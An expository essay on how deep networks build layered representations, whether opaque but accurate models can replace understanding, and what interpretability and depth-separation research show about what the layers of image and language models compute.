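# Layered representations in deep learning, and whether accuracy can stand in for understanding

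## Deep networks, prediction and the meanings of "opaque"

Deep learning is machine learning that uses artificial neural networks with many layers. Such a network takes in numbers that describe a case, such as the pixels of a chest scan or the entries on a loan application, and returns numbers that serve as a prediction, such as the probability of cancer or default. An engineer chooses the network's general form and a training procedure, and the procedure then sets the network's internal numbers from examples. Nobody writes the rules that turn the input into a prediction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of these systems, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

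Deep networks often make very good predictions, and hospitals, banks and courts make many decisions that better predictions would improve. People usually expect reasons for these decisions. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether accuracy can stand in for those reasons, partly because the word "opaque" has several meanings.

### Neurons and layers

The computing unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function *g*. With two inputs, the neuron computes *g*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). A common choice for *g* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron's output is called its activation.

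A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) takes the fully connected design as the basic case. In this design, every neuron in a layer receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" layers, and "activation" can also mean the list of numbers that a whole layer produces.

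The nonlinear function looks like a detail, but without it the layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The textbook demonstration, which Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, goes through, is a function called XOR ("exclusive or"). It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should return 1 exactly when they differ. No single weighted sum plus a constant can do this. For any such sum, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0), yet XOR needs the first pair of outputs to be low and the second pair to be high. Two hidden neurons are enough to get round the problem:

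| Inputs x₁, x₂ | h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer changes how the inputs are represented. On the original axes, the two cases whose correct output is 1 are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them from the other two. On the axes h₁ and h₂, both cases land on the point (1,0), which a line can separate from (0,0) and (2,1). *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course book, treats this as the principle underlying all of deep learning: a hard problem becomes easy under the right representation, and hidden layers learn representations.

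### Training

A person who already knew the answer chose the weights in the table. Training has to find weights from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs. It uses a measure of error called the loss, such as the squared difference between the network's output and the correct output. Gradient descent calculates how fast the loss would change if a given weight increased slightly, then moves that weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this for every weight.

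Suppose the hidden neurons are already as in the table, but the two output weights start at 1 and −1. The inputs (1,1) then give 1×2 − 1×1 = 1, but the label is 0. For squared error, the slope for an output weight is twice the error times the activation that the weight multiplies, so the slopes are 2×1×2 = 4 and 2×1×1 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.6 and −1.2, and (1,1) now gives exactly 0. But the same step changes the output for (1,0) from 1, which was correct, to 0.6. A step on that example raises the first weight to 0.68, and the next example raises it again. After about fifty passes through the four cases, the weights are near 0.99 and −1.98, close to the hand-picked 1 and −2.

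Real training adjusts the hidden layers as well. An algorithm called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the slopes layer by layer, working backwards from the output. The computer repeats the cycle on small random batches of examples, often adjusting billions of weights. Each hidden neuron ends up computing whatever happened to reduce the loss, rather than doing a job that someone assigned to it.

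To learn whether a trained network works beyond its training examples, engineers measure its accuracy on other cases. This is called validation, and in medicine it can go as far as a clinical trial. Measuring accuracy takes only predictions and correct answers, so engineers can do it thoroughly without looking inside the network. This is why a model can be accurate even if nobody understands how it works.

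### Seeing every weight and understanding none of it

The XOR network has nine adjustable numbers, and a person can explain what it does. One hidden neuron counts the ones among the inputs, and the other is active only when both inputs are ones. The output is the count, unless the second neuron is active and cancels it. Nobody can give an account like this of a large network, even with full access to it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students can easily follow the code. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Its makers can inspect any of them and run any experiment they like, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

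Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that understanding, at least for humans, requires compression. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and every short list leaves out a great deal that matters. Researchers had shrunk image-recognition networks to around 100,000 parameters (the weights and biases together), but a hundred thousand numbers are no more readable than a million. On their view, the deeper reason is that the world the network has learned about is itself hard to compress. What an adult knows about balloons (they are rubber or foil, clowns carry them, a famous song has red ones) does not follow from any principle, and a network that recognizes thousands of kinds of object has to store a similar collection of facts for each. This is an argument from plausibility, and Lillicrap and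 Kording accept that it could fail, since someone may yet find an intermediate language in which trained networks have short descriptions.

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three kinds of opacity, a division that has become standard. The first is secrecy, as when a lender keeps its scoring formula confidential to protect its business or to stop applicants from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code even when a company publishes it. The third comes from the learned computation itself, which remains opaque even to a competent reader with full access because of its size and because its form does not match the steps in which people reason. A court order can end secrecy, and training or a hired expert can make up for lack of expertise, but these remedies do not make the computation itself less opaque. The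 dispute over high-stakes decisions is mostly about this third kind.

"Size and form" is still rather loose, and Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* tries to make it more precise. The test is to take a model that everyone finds clear, add one property suspected of causing opacity, and see whether the model becomes opaque. Nonlinearity is a common suspect, but one of Søgaard's clear models is nonlinear. It is a tiny decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, which labels red cylinders and blue boxes "1" and red boxes and blue cylinders "0". This is XOR again, with "red" and "box" as the two inputs, and nobody finds it puzzling. Increasing the size does make a tree opaque, because no reader can grasp a million nested conditions, even if each one is trivial. Søgaard conjectures that no small model is opaque in this sense, but concedes that there is no proof that size is the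 only cause. The form of a network also affects how much its size hinders understanding. In a large linear model a reader can at least consider one input at a time, while in a deep network the effect of one weight depends on many others.

If a network is opaque because of its size, how opaque it is depends on the reader, and since November 2026 some readers have been language models. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 raw weights of a small game-playing network, and Astra identified the game as Breakout without using tools. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objected that the network's inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", so a person could also name most of the games from a simple heat map of the first layer. *Mixed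 Signals* (2026) gives the objection some support. On networks trained on recordings of brain and heart activity, no language model could tell from the weights what the network was for; the best score was 0.33, compared with 0.29 on untrained control networks.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports a much larger test of Astra. Astra solved all 448 problems in which the weights of a small network determine the answer by themselves, such as finding the network's maximum output. It solved 514 of the 742 problems in which the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra had not seen. Of its 243 failures overall, 241 involved weights learned from data. That is roughly what Lillicrap and Kording's argument would lead one to expect, since learned weights are in part a record of the world, and the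 weights alone do not contain the rest of the information about it. The next version, Astra 6.2, did much better on a hard subset. All these networks are small, though, and a doctor who relies on one model to explain another now has two opaque models to worry about, unless the answer comes with something a person can check. A good share of Astra's solutions do, because they rest on mathematics that a human engineer can verify.

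### What "interpretable" can mean

Interpretability, the opposite of opacity, is no clearer. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2018) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished several things they might mean by it.

The strictest sense of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction. The XOR network and a short decision tree both qualify, but Lipton argues that no family of models qualifies automatically. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a large tree.

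A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own, as when one node of a tree stands for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This is a weaker demand on size but a stronger one on the ingredients, because a model built on anonymous or heavily processed inputs cannot meet it. Even where it holds, the meanings can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. (Lipton also lists algorithmic transparency, which concerns guarantees about the training procedure, such as a proof that it always reaches the same solution. Deep learning mostly lacks these.)

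Post hoc explanation leaves a model's workings unchanged. Once the model exists, a second procedure explains its output with a sentence in English, a map of the pixels that mattered most, or a few similar past cases. The approach is attractive because the model loses no accuracy. Lipton observes that humans have only this kind of interpretability, since people may well decide by one process and explain the decision by another. Defenders of opaque models emphasize this point, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because people can give sincere but false accounts of why they turned a candidate down.

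These senses give the two options that matter for high-stakes decisions. The first is an inherently interpretable model, which its designers constrain in training so that people can follow the actual computation. If a lender scores applicants with a short table of points, a refused applicant can add up the points, and the sum is the reason for the refusal. The second is an opaque model with an explanation attached. For example, a deep network refuses the loan, and another program reports that the applicant's debts counted most. That report is a claim about the network that may be correct, but somebody has to check it.

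### Association and cause

Training rewards a network for predicting the label, so the network can use any feature of the data that correlates with the label. Lipton notes that if basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of photographs, a classifier may learn to call every orange object a basketball. It will still score well on new photographs from the same source, because orange and basketballs are associated there. An association differs from a cause, which is a factor that would change the outcome if it were changed. Two things can be strongly associated because an unrecorded third factor causes both.

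Credit scoring shows why the difference matters. Borrowers who use only a small share of their available credit tend to repay, so that share is a useful predictor. But a borrower can raise their score by getting a higher credit limit and spending the same amount, even though they have no more money. The association is good enough for a lender who only wants to know who will probably repay, as long as borrowers do not change their behavior in response. Someone who wants to *make* repayment more likely needs to know what causes it, which high accuracy on past borrowers does not show.

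This is a separate problem from opacity, though the two are often confused. The points table that anyone can add up and the flu model whose vaccination weight changes sign are also built from associations. A knowledgeable person who can read a model can notice an association that looks wrong, which is valuable, but being readable does not make a model's associations causal.

Some people think we should use whichever model validation shows to be the most accurate, even if nobody can say how it works. The philosopher Alex John London has defended this view for medicine. Others, most famously the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, think nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision where an interpretable one would do.

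## What the layers of trained networks contain

Nobody can follow a large network's computation from input to output, but researchers have learned a good deal about what its layers respond to. According to the popular summary, the first layers detect simple things, later layers combine them, and the last layers represent whole objects or ideas. This is roughly right about what the layers of image networks contain, but misleading about what those networks rely on. For language models, even its description of what the layers contain is doubtful.

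### From edges to objects

Most of this work on images has used convolutional networks. A neuron in such a network has weights for only a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies those same weights at every position, producing a map of activations that are high wherever the patch fits the weights. In the first layer the weights apply directly to pixels, so they can be printed as small pictures, which show edges at various angles and blobs of colour. In higher layers the weights apply to the activations of other neurons, and printing them shows nothing useful.

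In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus traced activations backwards through a network. They chose a neuron, found the nine image patches that activated it most strongly, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and passed the neuron's activation back down through the layers to the pixels. Some layers keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so the method records where each maximum was and puts it back there on the way down. The output is a picture of the pattern that caused the activation.

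Zeiler and Fergus applied this method to a network trained on 1.3 million photographs. Barez and colleagues count this work among the first modern studies of network internals. Neurons in the second layer responded to corners and to edges between colours. Those in the third responded to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The image patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer neuron had nothing obvious in common, but the traced pictures showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects.

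When people judge nine pictures by eye, they can easily see the pattern they hope to find. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured the match by counting pixels instead. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked about 1,200 concepts, including colours, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron, they took the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. The score was the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, and they counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. If a neuron's region and the marked lamps each cover 100 pixels, the neuron counts as a lamp detector with only 8 shared pixels, since 8/192 is about 0.042.

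Bau and colleagues still found a progression from simple to complex features. Detectors for colours and textures dominated the early layers, and detectors for objects and parts were most common in the last convolutional layer. The researchers then replaced a layer's neurons with random mixtures of them that preserved all the layer's information and could support exactly the same accuracy. Far fewer of the mixtures than of the original neurons matched a concept. This showed that training had aligned some features with single neurons, even though the network did not need that alignment to be equally accurate.

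Unlike those two studies, *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, shows how the features of one layer form those of the next. It does so for a few cases in InceptionV1, an image network from Google. In one case, a neuron that responds to cars takes input from three neurons in the layer below, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Its input covers a patch five positions high and five wide, so it has a grid of 25 weights for each of the three. The weights for windows are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, and the weights for wheels are the other way round. The weights for car bodies are positive, and largest towards the bottom.

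A simplified version of the neuron leaves out the car body and shrinks the window and wheel grids to two cells each, top and bottom. The window weights are 1 on top and −1 below, and the wheel weights are the reverse. A window above a wheel then gives 1 + 1 = 2, while a wheel above a window gives −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. The neuron computes something close to "windows on top, wheels underneath", and a person can read that rule off the weights. This is about as well as anyone understands any part of a deep network. The next layer is harder to understand because InceptionV1 stores cars there partly on neurons that respond mainly to dogs, an example of superposition (storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions).

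### Texture and shape

Finding a wheel detector in a network does not show how much the output depends on wheels. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos, Patricia Rubisch and colleagues measured how much people and networks rely on shape and texture. They made pictures in which the two disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose it 22% of the time. When the researchers retrained the same design on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the network's figure rose to 81%. So the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

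In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019), Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that classified images using only local detail. It scored patches of about 33 by 33 pixels separately and added up the results, ignoring where in the image each patch came from. The correct label was still among its five highest-scoring labels 87.6% of the time. A network can evidently do well on ordinary photographs without combining parts into an object.

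However, the networks may not rely mainly on texture. Tom Burgert, Oliver Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that pictures with conflicting cues force an artificial choice between them. They removed one kind of cue at a time and measured the loss in accuracy. Standard convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, meaning small stretches of contour, and newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence. Networks for medical images depended most on colour. These findings correct the earlier result but do not support the ladder from edges to whole objects, because small contours are only fragments of objects. Accuracy on photographs similar to the training images does not show which cue a network relies on, as with Lipton's orange basketballs.

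### The running sum in a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Almost all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + neuron output

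The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The neuron part works on one token's stream at a time, with neurons like those in the XOR network. At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than which token it belongs to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so whatever layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 40 unless a layer in between has subtracted it. A late layer can therefore use the output of a very early one directly, and the layers of a transformer need not form a sequence in which each builds only on the one before. The design also makes possible a technique called the logit lens, in which researchers apply the final table of weights to the stream at an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict if the remaining layers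 added nothing.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized a similar sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which explanation is correct.

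They used attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's neurons. The substitute has far more units than the original (30 million for Haiku), and a training penalty keeps all but a few inactive at any moment. Researchers label each unit by reading the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they correct the substitute's errors so that its output matches the model's exactly, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. The influence of one unit on another is then the first unit's activation times the weight between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these links, so a program discards the weak ones. This typically removes nine-tenths of the units and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. People then group the remaining units by meaning.

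In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" units activate "Texas" units, while "capital" units activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to units that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. So the model works the answer out in two steps and also has something like a memorized association.

These findings describe the substitute, which might work differently from the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but left the "name a capital" units largely unchanged, and the model then output the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "name a capital" units made it output words that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they took the "California" units from a similar prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of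 the Texas units, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This result is convincing, but it covers only one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Without the corrections, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as that model only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easy ones. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

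### The J-space

An attribution graph covers one prompt at a time. In July 2026 Anthropic published a way to read the stream that is much quicker to apply. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns in the stream that make the model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer they calculated how a small change in the stream would alter the final layer's stream, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. Such a table of slopes is called a Jacobian, so they named the method the J-lens. It turns the stream at any layer into a ranked list of words. The J-space is everything that can be expressed by combining a small number of these word patterns, usually 25 at most.

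The lists often contain intermediate steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 outputs 49 with no written working. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top of the list a little over 70% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8% of the depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such words affect the answer by swapping them for others. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, its J-space contained "spider". Replacing the spider pattern with the ant pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

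Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This should not happen if the spider pattern simply contained some of the pattern for "8". The network can also use a single pattern to answer several questions. Swapping France for China changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent all at once. Swaps were less reliable across a wider set of questions, where 76 of 192 succeeded, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words.

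This method divides the layers into three bands. In roughly the first third the lists are noise, in the middle they contain abstract words that persist from token to token, and in the last tenth or so they switch to the word the model is about to output. The layers therefore resemble a ladder of abstraction, except that the abstract words are in the middle rather than at the top. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early noise could be a failure of the lens, so they looked for the start of the middle band without it. They fed the model blends of two country names in different proportions. In early layers the stream varied with the proportions, and from about 38% of the depth onwards it was close to its state for one country or the other.

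The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the stream. When the researchers deleted its ten most active patterns at every token, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification barely changed. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must also have represented the language elsewhere, in a form the J-lens does not detect.

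This limits how much the J-space can help someone understand a decision. The method searches for patterns tied to words, specifically single tokens, so it is bound to find the part of the computation that people can read. An outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, also describes the J-space as a useful approximation of the model's real working space. The core finding does seem to hold up elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the results on a model with public weights.

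### Whether later layers compose or refine

The Dallas and spider examples are each a single prompt, and the researchers chose the Dallas prompt because their method worked on it. Measurements across whole models give much less support to the idea that layers form a ladder. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and recorded what changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the output of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected the prediction for the current token, but had little effect on the layers above it and almost none on the processing of later tokens. They interpret this to mean that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of an answer and builds nothing new for other layers to use.

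If layers did compose, a model should use later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this, either in harder mathematics problems or in questions that require more steps. They also tried to predict each layer of a 48-layer Qwen 2.5 model from each layer of a 28-layer one. The best matches were at the same relative depth, as if the larger model were a stretched copy of the smaller.

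Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the result in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* They found that the share of layers that contributed substantially stayed about the same from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and that models trained for long written reasoning used no more of their depth than ordinary ones. They admit that some of their measures are shaky. For one 28-layer model, the point where real computation gives way to refinement was estimated at layer 20, 1 or 24, depending on the problem set.

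Deeper models predict better, and Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation that doesn't require the layers to form a hierarchy. They estimate that the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly proportional to one over the number of layers, so doubling the layers about halves it. Averaging has the same effect, because the mean of *n* independent estimates has 1/*n* of the variance of a single one. In a model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers changed the residual stream drastically, but the middle layers made small changes of similar size for 99.6% of tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that most middle layers act like similar estimators whose errors partly cancel. If that is right, a given middle layer may have no interesting function of its own.

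Other experiments suggest that depth matters more than this. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read off the model's best guess for the next token after every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, a research model, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of guesses after the first layer but only about a third of final predictions, and later layers overturned most of the early guesses. Predictions of words like "the" settled in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. On multiple-choice questions, the first half of the network moved the permitted answers to the top of the ranking and the second half chose among them, which is a substantial step even if it counts as refinement.

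*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of whether harder problems take more layers. It uses family puzzles, such as working out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister. Each added relative makes the chain one step longer. The answer is always a single token, whereas earlier studies averaged over all the tokens of longer answers. Short and long chains looked alike in most small models, but in several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains. The effect was clearer in models trained further on the puzzles. Csordás and colleagues had seen something similar in small models trained from scratch on mathematics. This suggests that transformers can learn to combine steps across layers, but that ordinary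 training on text does little to encourage this.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without going through both steps. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) looked for the intermediate result between layers in tasks such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. In that task, the opposite appeared clearly before the translation did. But for many other correct answers there was no trace of the intermediate result, and across tasks its presence was only weakly related to accuracy. The direct link from Dallas to Austin is probably an example of the same thing.

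The arithmetic example is still hard to reconcile with the claim that later layers only refine, since 21, 42 and 49 appeared one after another in the last third of the network. This may be partly because several of the measurements are based on how much a layer changes the stream, which could easily miss a computation that occupies less than a tenth of it. But that doesn't explain another result from Csordás and colleagues, who erased individual tokens from the stream and observed the effect on the output directly. They found that the later steps of a sum didn't use later layers than the earlier steps did, though they tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model than Opus 4.5. Most likely, large models do compose across layers on some problems, but use most of their depth for gradual correction most of the time.

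A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take when it must answer at once. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by the number of equations in the solution. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, answering directly, got 45.5% right when there was one equation and 15.4% when there were seven or more. When it wrote out its working, it scored between 82% and 88% in every group. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next token, so the model can run through all its layers again using the intermediate result.

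## Why depth helps: learning from data built in levels

Some tasks seem to require a network to build complex features out of simple ones, though trained networks do not always use their layers this way. Theorists first showed that a deep network can compute certain functions with far fewer neurons than a shallow one, which has only one or two hidden layers. More recently, they have shown that depth can make a task learnable from a realistic number of examples. The later result matters more because a network that could compute the right answer is useless if training never finds the weights to do so.

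### Functions that need many layers

One hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, provided it has enough neurons. Any advantage of depth in computing such functions must therefore lie in how many neurons the network needs. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, demonstrated this advantage with a zigzag. The starting point is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Three ReLU neurons can compute it:

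f(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½))

A second copy of the same three neurons can take the first copy's output, f(x), as its input. As x goes from 0 to ½, f(x) goes from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete peak. As x goes from ½ to 1, f(x) goes back from 1 to 0, and the second copy traces another peak. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks, so ten copies, with 30 neurons in all, produce 512. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron can add only one bend to the graph. A zigzag with 512 peaks and 511 valleys has 1,023 bends, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 neurons to produce it.

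Extra layers multiply the number of bends in the function a network computes, while extra neurons in a layer only add to it. Telgarsky proved that for any whole number k, some network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes a function that no network with at most k layers and at most 2^k neurons can match to within an average error of 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 neurons, while a network of 20 layers or fewer would need more than a million to match it that closely.

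The deep network in that comparison has 16,008 layers, but even a single extra layer can make an exponential difference. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) found a function that a small three-layer network can express but a two-layer network can't approximate well unless its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The function depends roughly on the input's distance from a central point. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves that ReLU networks have an exponential gap of this sort between each depth and the next.

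These results are all based on counting neurons, and the advantage of depth can disappear under another measure. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm that reflects the size of the weights, and finds little or no benefit from depth for Telgarsky's zigzag. Each copy doubles the slope of the graph, and the norm needed for this repeated doubling grows exponentially with depth.

### Expressing a function and learning it

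A more serious problem is that a network cannot learn the zigzag through training. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent fails to learn a version that jumps between +1 and −1, even when the network is deep enough to represent it.

A network with random starting weights computes a comparatively smooth function. A small change to one weight raises or lowers the output over wide stretches of the input. Within each stretch, the target is +1 about half the time and −1 the other half, so the change reduces the error about as often as it increases it. The slope of the loss is therefore almost exactly zero. Malach and colleagues note that it is too small to distinguish from zero at ordinary computer precision, so training never gets started.

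Their general theorem is that gradient descent on a deep network can make progress on a function only if some three-layer network can do at least slightly better than a trivial guess. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and gradients averaged over all possible inputs. Engineers mostly use ReLU-like functions and small random batches, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover most practical training. It still suggests that when depth helps a network *learn* a task, a shallow network should be able to do slightly better than a trivial guess but need enormous resources to reach high accuracy.

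### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial tasks whose data is built in levels, imitating the way a picture contains a face, the face contains eyes, and the eyes contain edges. Each example starts from its label, which a rule rewrites into s symbols. Further rules rewrite each of those into s more, and this continues for L levels. The network receives only the label and the s^L symbols in the bottom row.

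Each symbol has m equally likely rewritings. The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. No two symbols at the same level share a rewriting, so the bottom row always determines the label.

Suppose that s = 2, L = 3 and m = 4, with four labels and four symbols at each level. An input is then a string of eight letters, and the lowest set of rules might look like this:

| Hidden symbol | Possible rewritings |
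|---|---|
| P | ab, ad, ca, dd |
| Q | aa, bc, cb, cd |
| R | ac, ba, bd, db |
| S | bb, cc, da, dc |

Rewritings of the same symbol are called synonyms. The strings abcbddba and cacbadba both come from P, Q, P, R, although they differ in three of their eight letters. This difference doesn't affect the label, so a layer that gives synonyms the same representation discards only irrelevant detail.

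Merging synonyms also shortens the next layer's input from eight letters to four symbols. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible inputs but only 4⁴ = 256 possible strings of hidden symbols one level up. Merging synonyms again leaves 16 possible strings, and a third merge leaves the four labels.

The network never receives P, Q, R or S, so it has to learn which pairs are synonyms from the labels alone. This is possible because random rules are uneven. For example, P has two rewritings that start with "a" and none that start with "b", and similar unevenness at higher levels makes P more common under some labels than others. Suppose 40% of inputs that begin with ab have the first label, when an even spread would be 25%. Then 40% of inputs that begin with ca must also have that label, because both pairs come from P and nothing else about the input depends on which pair the rule produced. Pairs that come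 from Q will almost certainly have a different percentage.

### How many examples this takes

Learning requires enough examples for these differences to stand out from chance. There are v symbols at each level and n labels. Below a given label, L successive choices among m rewritings determine the pair at a given position, so m^L routes are spread over mv possible pairs, an average of m^L/(mv) routes per pair. If the choices are roughly independent, the number of routes varies from pair to pair by a fraction of about one over the square root of that average, and this variation is the signal that must stand out from chance.

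A training set of N examples contains about N/(nmv) cases of a given pair with a given label. The noise is the relative sampling error in this count, which is about one over the square root of the count. The signal matches the noise when N/(nmv) = m^L/(mv), or N = n·m^L, which doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that the number of examples a deep network needs is proportional to m^L, while the number a shallow one needs grows like m^(s^L). In the example, ignoring constants, the deep network needs 4³ = 64 examples and the shallow one needs 4⁸ = 65,536. (Including the factor for the four labels raises the first number to 256.) The second number is as large as the number of possible inputs, so a shallow network would learn hardly anything until it had nearly all of them to memorize. A fourth level of rules would multiply the deep network's requirement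 by four, to 256, and square the shallow network's, to about 4.3 billion.

The experiments very closely matched this conjecture's prediction for deep networks. Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one more layer than the task had levels, and recorded how many examples brought the error below a tenth of that from guessing. This number followed n·m^L across different values of m, L and n. Fully connected deep networks behaved similarly. For two-layer networks, the number of examples grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. The researchers tested this only on hierarchies with two levels and pairs of symbols, so the formula for larger hierarchies is an extrapolation.

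They also checked that the deep networks were solving the task by merging synonyms. They replaced all the pairs in an input with random synonyms and measured how far a layer's activations moved, relative to the distance between two unrelated inputs. In a three-level task, the second layer and those above it stopped responding to these swaps at about the training-set size where the error fell. Swaps one level higher in the hierarchy stopped affecting the third layer and those above it, and so on. On this task, at least, successive layers do capture successive levels of the hierarchy.

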